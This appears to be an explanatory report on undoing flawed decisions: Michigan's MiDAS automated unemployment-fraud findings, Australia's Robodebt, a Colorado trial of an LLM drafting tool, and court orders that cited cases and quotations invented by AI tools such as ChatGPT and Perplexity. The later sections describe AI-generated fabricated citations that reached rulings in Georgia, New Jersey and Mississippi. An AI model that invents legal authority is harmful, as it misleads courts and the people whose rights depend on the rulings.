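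In the cases with averaged wages, staff reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so many of these reversals mean only that fraud was not proven. Before the review, claimants who failed to reply had that counted against them. During the review, an employer's failure to reply counted in the claimant's favour, which seems the right default when the agency makes the accusation.

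Appeals had already pointed to a problem. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, while the computer was still issuing findings. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016) reports that judges had affirmed only 8 percent of the findings of misrepresentation. The union federation concluded that 92 percent of the accused were innocent, but that share includes cases that judges had modified, dismissed or sent back to the agency. People who appeal may also have stronger cases than those who don't, although the review of unappealed cases led to a similar result for the computer's own findings.

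### Reviewing without waiting for an appeal

The agency began with people who had appealed. In August 2015 it disclosed that it was pulling back 8,500 cases that were waiting for a judge, for its own staff to review. By 21 September they had reviewed 7,328 and confirmed fraud in 582, according to FOX 17 (2015). This review did not help people who had missed the appeal deadline, some of whom had never seen the accusation. In 2016 the agency turned to findings the computer had made alone, and in 2017 to those with some staff involvement. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, had pressed the state to review every case on its own initiative.

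The agency sensibly started with the computer's own findings, since they were the most likely to be wrong. But it had taken money in only a minority of cases. The 20,965 reversals in the first review led to repayments to 2,571 people, and in the staff cases the agency owed a refund in 13 percent of the reversals. Starting with the people whose wages or tax refunds it was taking would have ended the worst harm sooner, and its collection records should have made them easy to find.

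An agency can finish such a review only if it can list every decision that used the faulty method. Michigan counted 53,633 cases in late 2016 and about 50,000 in early 2017, but the final review covered 62,784, not counting 4,955 that people had settled through appeals. The final announcement doesn't explain the increase. One possible obstacle is that MiDAS did not distinguish fraud determinations from others, according to the legislature's 2016 analysis. If each record had named the rule behind the decision, as the previous section recommends, staff could have searched for every case with averaged wages.

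The agency should also have stopped collecting until it had reviewed a case. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised to keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending. That didn't protect people who hadn't appealed, and most of the review concerned them.

Pausing collection in all the cases would have cost the agency little. The penalty was four times the overpayment, so reversing a fraud finding removes 80 percent of the debt before interest, even if the overpayment was real. Suppose the agency is collecting $1,000 in each of 100 cases like those in the first review, and it reverses 93 of the findings. At least $74,400 of the $100,000 was never due. A pause would only delay payment of the rest, while a person out of work may need the money for this month's rent.

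Reversing a finding also means undoing the decisions that relied on it. In Michigan, those included penalties, interest, garnished wages, intercepted tax refunds and sometimes prosecutions. The state dropped criminal charges only in July 2017, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), nearly two years after it stopped relying on the computer alone.

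Penalties and interest went into a state fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. The fund also received interest that employers owed on late contributions, so not all of the money came from MiDAS. But when a government spends penalties before the findings behind them are secure, it makes them harder to refund.

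The legislature changed the rules for future cases. A law passed in December 2016 bars fraud findings based solely on a computer-identified discrepancy and requires weekly wage data to establish fraud from unreported earnings. The Michigan Legislature's *Unemployment Insurance Agency (UIA) Revisions* (2017) describes a second package, which cut the penalty for a first offence to the amount obtained by fraud. The package also extended the period for reopening fraud cases to three years, required the agency to reconsider a case if the notice had gone to the wrong address, and provided for refunds of interest when the agency had caused the overpayment.

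### What a refund could not repair

The agency said its reviews led to $20.8 million in refunds. It had reversed 43,928 findings, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, so refunds averaged about $470 per reversal. Most people received no refund because the agency had collected nothing from them.

In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but in June 2015 the agency intercepted his tax refund. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it then returned everything it had taken. His lawsuit, which he also brought on behalf of others, therefore raised the question of whether people in his position were owed more than their money back.

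First the courts had to decide whether he had sued in time. He had six months to file, and nine had passed since the accusation but fewer than three since the seizure. In 2017 an appeals court ruled that he was too late. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed in 2019, holding that the period began when the agency took his property. A second plaintiff, Teddy Broe, could also continue, but a third had missed the deadline. Counting from the seizure is much fairer to people who first hear of an automated decision when their money is taken.

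In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that the plaintiffs could seek damages. The majority reasoned that a constitutional right without a remedy is no right at all, and that the unemployment law offered no adequate remedy for a seizure without proper notice. Two of the dissenters objected that only the legislature can create a claim for damages against the state. That objection concerns who may provide a remedy, not whether the existing one was adequate. Broe's case suggests that it wasn't, because the agency sent its notices to an online account he no longer used and then initially rejected his appeal as late. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true, because at that stage it had to assume they were.

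In October 2022 the state agreed to settle the case for $20 million, on top of the earlier refunds. By then some of the accused had gone through bankruptcy. A later payment can compensate them, but it can't restore the years they spent without credit or with a fraud finding against their name.

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, its Robodebt scheme calculated debts by spreading people's annual income from tax records evenly over fortnights, and left people to disprove the debts. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and in May 2020 it announced refunds of about A$721 million on some 470,000 debts. It refunded debts that relied on averaging without first deciding whether each person had been overpaid. This was faster than Michigan's case-by-case review but may have returned some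 money that people owed. A royal commission, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts under the scheme.

### Software that drafts the questions

Michigan announced in December 2023 that it would replace its old computer system (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023). Colorado has meanwhile tested a much narrower use of automation. Magesh and colleagues worked with the state to build a tool in which language models suggest topics to follow up and draft questions to the claimant or employer. An adjudicator edits the questions and decides the case, so a bad draft can waste people's time but can't by itself cause the state to take a tax refund.

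The researchers tested the tool on old claims, so no mistake could affect a claimant. Eight adjudicators alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and produced 788 drafts. Reviewers from the state's quality-assurance team and senior management then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance. The reviewers saw no overall difference in quality. Editing took up much of the time the tool might have saved, and the adjudicators used its draft unchanged only 22 percent of the time.

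In 90 comparisons with the questions that the state had originally sent, reviewers preferred the software's unedited draft 54 percent of the time and the original 31 percent. Without a control group, this would have looked like a success, but reviewers also preferred what the adjudicators wrote without the tool to the original questions, by 56 percent to 26. These adjudicators may have been unusually experienced, and they had no backlog and knew that somebody was studying their work. Any of these could explain the improvement over the original questions.

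The tool may help weaker adjudicators more. Two of them said that it often suggested topics they would have missed, and reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with it. Two people are too few to show this, especially since the researchers grouped adjudicators by the adjudicators' own opinions of the tool.

The trial measured the quality of the questions but didn't test whether they led to better decisions. Its cases involved people who had left their jobs, not accusations of fraud, and nobody sent the new questions to a claimant. The researchers propose measuring appeal rates and the time to a decision in later work. A state that adopts such a tool should also check a random sample of final decisions against weekly payroll records, because someone who never sees a question can't answer it and may not appeal.

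## Court rulings that relied on citations invented by AI

CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations* reports that Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, has documented more than 1,600 incidents worldwide in which material invented by AI reached courts or arbitrators. Sometimes the judge doesn't notice, and the invented material ends up in the ruling. When a ruling is found to cite an invented precedent, there is usually only one decision to reconsider, and its result may still be right. Michigan, by contrast, reopened its fraud findings in bulk because the same faulty method had produced thousands of them.

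A court can *correct* a ruling by changing its text while the result stays in force, or *withdraw* it by taking back both the text and the result. It *reissues* a withdrawn ruling by filing a new version, which may reach the same result. A court, usually a higher one, can also *vacate* a ruling by cancelling its legal force, and a judge then normally has to decide the question again.

### An order that nobody could review

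Nimat Shahid's husband filed for divorce in Georgia in April 2022. He notified her only by publication, which requires a diligent search for the other spouse first, and obtained a final judgment that July. In October 2023 she asked the court to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas and he had not made a proper effort to find her. The judge refused. The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appears to have drafted the judge's order, which cited two non-existent cases. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court’s Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, notes that it is not new for judges to sign a party's draft with invented cases in it.

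Shahid pointed out the two invented cases when she appealed. According to the Court of Appeals of Georgia's ruling in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), Lynch ignored the accusation and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were bad. Lynch also asked for attorney's fees, citing another invented case. The court fined her $2,500, the most it could.

Because the hearing had no transcript on file, the Georgia appeals court would normally have presumed that the trial judge had followed the law. Instead, it held that the invented cases rebutted that presumption and made meaningful review impossible, so it vacated the order and required a new hearing. It did not say whether the husband had searched hard enough. The divorce stayed in force, and the court left the question of whether to set it aside to the new hearing.

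The order stood for at least eleven months. The Court of Appeals of Georgia had agreed to hear the appeal by 18 July 2024 (*Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam*, 2024) and vacated the order on 30 June 2025. The text of a vacated order stays in the court file, so people can still read it to find out what went wrong.

### Two federal orders taken off the docket

On the same day, a federal judge in New Jersey, Julien Neals, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the company CorMedix. The company's lawyer wrote to him on 22 July about errors in the opinion. According to Grassley (2025), a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, the opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited, misstated the outcomes of other cases, and attributed statements to the defendants that they denied making. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after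 lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the company was not asking Neals to reconsider the result. He withdrew the opinion on 23 July, 23 days after issuing it. In late August he issued a corrected opinion and again refused to dismiss the suit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

Neals (2025) explained in an October letter meant for the Senate that a law school intern had violated his policy by using ChatGPT for research. Someone had then docketed an early draft by mistake, before its usual review. He removed the draft from public view so that nobody would rely on it, though the clerk's office keeps a copy. In a footnote to the final opinion, the court acknowledges that it "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrew it. The footnote doesn't mention that the draft contained false quotations.

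On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Wingate's order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted phrases that aren't in the law, and cited declarations by four people who don't appear in the record. According to *Motion filed to correct errant federal order blocking Mississippi's anti-DEI law* (Magnolia Tribune, 2025), both sides noticed errors, and the state attorney general's office asked for a clarification on 22 July. Wingate replaced the order the next day with a version that kept the same result and the original date.

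The state asked Wingate to restore the original order to the docket as a superseded order. He refused, called the errors "clerical" and added, "No further explanation is warranted," as quoted in a letter to him from Grassley (2025). In October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft that reached the docket without the usual review. He said that by "clerical" he had meant that staff failed to confirm certain information, not that the core legal reasoning was wrong.

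Wingate also said he had hidden the original so that nobody would cite it. Labeling it "withdrawn" would have served that purpose and preserved the evidence. Grassley asked both judges to put the originals back, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. The Mississippi original is still public only because the state had attached it to a motion. The auditors of OpenAI's proofs handled their own mistake better by withdrawing the false objection but keeping an explanation of it on record.

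### The invented case that survived the correction

Wingate's replacement order still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, a case that does not exist. The news site Mississippi Today reported this on 28 July 2025. In August, Wingate nevertheless issued a preliminary injunction that incorporated the replacement order. The injunction blocks parts of the law while the lawsuit continues. *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, quotes the judges in the later appeal ruling as saying that the false citation came to light at oral argument. Mississippi Today had first reported it about a year earlier.

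The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, vacated the injunction on 22 October 2026 and ordered a new judge for the case. The court considered whether a judge can fairly decide that his own error made no difference. Wingate had cut the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. According to the extracts in Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026), the court took this as a possible sign that he would struggle to set his earlier views aside. It added that embarrassment might tempt any judge in his position to prove that he had been right.

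The court also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent, so the ruling doesn't establish that an invented citation alone is enough to undo an injunction. One of the three judges joined only the paragraph that vacates the injunction and reassigns the case, and none of them decided whether the law is constitutional. Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) explains that the blocked parts of the law could take effect once the deadline for requesting a rehearing had passed. So either the state lost about 14 months of enforcement to an unjustified injunction, or teachers lose the protection of a justified one because the judge defended it badly.

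### Claims that anyone could have checked

It is easy to check whether a precedent exists. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties"* (2025) reprints the false citation from Mississippi, which included a volume and page number, 503 F.2d 422, that anyone with a legal database could have looked up. It may take two years to learn whether a clear mammogram was right, so it makes sense to keep that question open, but if an order has 20 citations and each takes five minutes to look up, a clerk can check them all in under two hours. A judge who signs the order without checking therefore can't claim that the truth was unknowable at the time.

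Both judges said their chambers already checked citations but had skipped this step for these drafts. That may explain the errors in the original orders, but not why an invented case remained in Wingate's replacement, which he issued after the state had told him about other inventions. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a printout of every cited case. Neals has replaced his oral ban on generative AI with a written one. The printouts seem the better safeguard, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, and the intern had already broken the oral ban.

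Someone still has to read the printouts of cited cases, because four of the 11 bad citations in Lynch's brief were to real cases that had nothing to do with her argument. The other seven were to invented cases.

### Accuracy, finality and Rule 60(b)

A wrong judgment is unfair to the loser, but if the loser could reopen it at any time, the winner would have trouble relying on it. People remarry after a divorce, and companies spend the damages they win. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b) compromises between accuracy and finality by listing six grounds on which a federal court may relieve someone of a final judgment. Every request must come within a reasonable time, and requests on three of the grounds must also come within a year of the judgment.

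| Ground | One-year limit? | Would an invented precedent qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake, inadvertence, surprise or excusable neglect | Yes | Often, since "mistake" includes a judge's legal errors (*Kemp v. United States*, 2022) |
| New evidence that reasonable diligence could not have uncovered in time | Yes | Hardly, since anyone could have looked the case up |
| Fraud, misrepresentation or misconduct by the opposing party | Yes | Possibly, if the opponent's lawyer supplied it |
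| The judgment is void | No | Not by itself; the court must have lacked jurisdiction or denied due process |
| The judgment has been satisfied, rests on an earlier judgment since overturned, or is no longer fair to enforce | No | Rarely, since no court can overturn a case that never existed |
| Any other reason that justifies relief | No | Only in extraordinary circumstances, and not to escape the one-year limit |

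None of the three rulings from 2025 came under this rule. Georgia's courts have their own rules, and the two federal orders were not final, so the judges could revise them before the cases ended. But Shahid's case shows how the rule's time limits would work. She asked to reopen her divorce 15 months after the judgment, which would be past the one-year limit for claiming a mistake. If her husband never properly notified her, however, the court had no jurisdiction over her and the judgment was void, so the one-year limit would not apply. The rule gives more time to someone who never had a chance to be heard than to someone who lost because of an error.

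Suppose instead that a company takes part in a federal trial, loses and pays $200,000. Fourteen months later, it discovers that the judge relied on a case invented by a chatbot and cited by the winner's lawyer. The one-year limit for claiming a mistake or misrepresentation has passed. A federal court can also set aside a judgment for fraud on the court, which has no such limit, but judges reserve this for grave and deliberate misconduct, so a lawyer's carelessness probably wouldn't be enough. The judgment would then stand, even if the real precedents favored the company.

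A timely request can also fail, because Rule 61 requires courts to disregard errors that don't affect anyone's substantial rights. If a judge cites an invented case for a rule that dozens of real cases support, the citation needs correcting, but a new trial would cost both sides money and end the same way.

### Would the result have been different?

One could make this a general test and reopen a decision only if it would have come out differently without the false claim. The CorMedix opinion is the best argument for the test. The company didn't ask for a different result, and Neals reached the same one again, so correcting the text would apparently have been enough.

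But Neals confirmed his own result, and a judge's repeating his own result is weak evidence that the error was harmless. Suppose judges repeat their result 95 percent of the time when the error made no difference and, from habit or embarrassment, 80 percent of the time when it did. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the repeated result raises the probability that the error was harmless from 50 to only 54 percent.

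The test can also be read in two ways. One question is what this judge would have done without the false citation, which depends on his state of mind, and perhaps not even he can answer it. The other is whether the real law supports the result, which other judges can work out, at least when the dispute is purely legal. A motion to dismiss is usually purely legal, because the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they amount to a valid claim. The Georgia case, however, depended on how hard a man had looked for his wife, and without a transcript the appeals court couldn't tell what the trial judge had made of the evidence. Someone could have checked whether the cited cases existed, but there may be no way to determine how they affected the judge.

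When nobody can tell whether invented citations changed a ruling, one side has to lose because of that doubt. If Shahid had needed to prove that the judge would otherwise have ruled for her, she would have failed, and her husband would have benefited from an order his own lawyer seems to have written. It would be fairer to reopen a decision unless the result would clearly have been the same without the citations. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that a Fifth Circuit judge took this approach at oral argument, asking whether the court could be confident that the invented citations had not swayed the decision.

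Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, goes further in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map*. He argues that invented authority should always lead to reversal, even when it didn't affect the outcome, because a higher court can't review reasoning that rests on cases that don't exist. That argument fits the Georgia order well. It is less convincing for a ruling that cites one invented case and ten real ones, because a higher court can still read the rest of the reasoning, and the winning party may have done nothing wrong.

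Automatic reversal would also give a lawyer who expects to lose a reason to let an invented case into the order and object later. California's courts have partly removed that incentive. In a dispute over visits to a dog, one side's lawyer cited two invented cases, and the other side's lawyer missed them and repeated them in a proposed order, which the court adopted. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) explains that the appeals court agreed this was an error but let the order stand because the party appealing had forfeited the objection. In May 2026, another California panel reversed a judgment in favour of a man accused of abusing his son, in which the judge had used the man's false citations despite a warning (Atkins, *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law*, 2026).

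Forfeiture encourages lawyers to check citations while a mistake is still easy to fix, but it also penalizes clients for what their lawyers overlooked and leaves open whether the order was right. That may be tolerable in a dispute between two people over a dog, but it would be much harder to accept in a case like Mississippi's, where the ruling affects teachers and students across the state who never had a chance to object.
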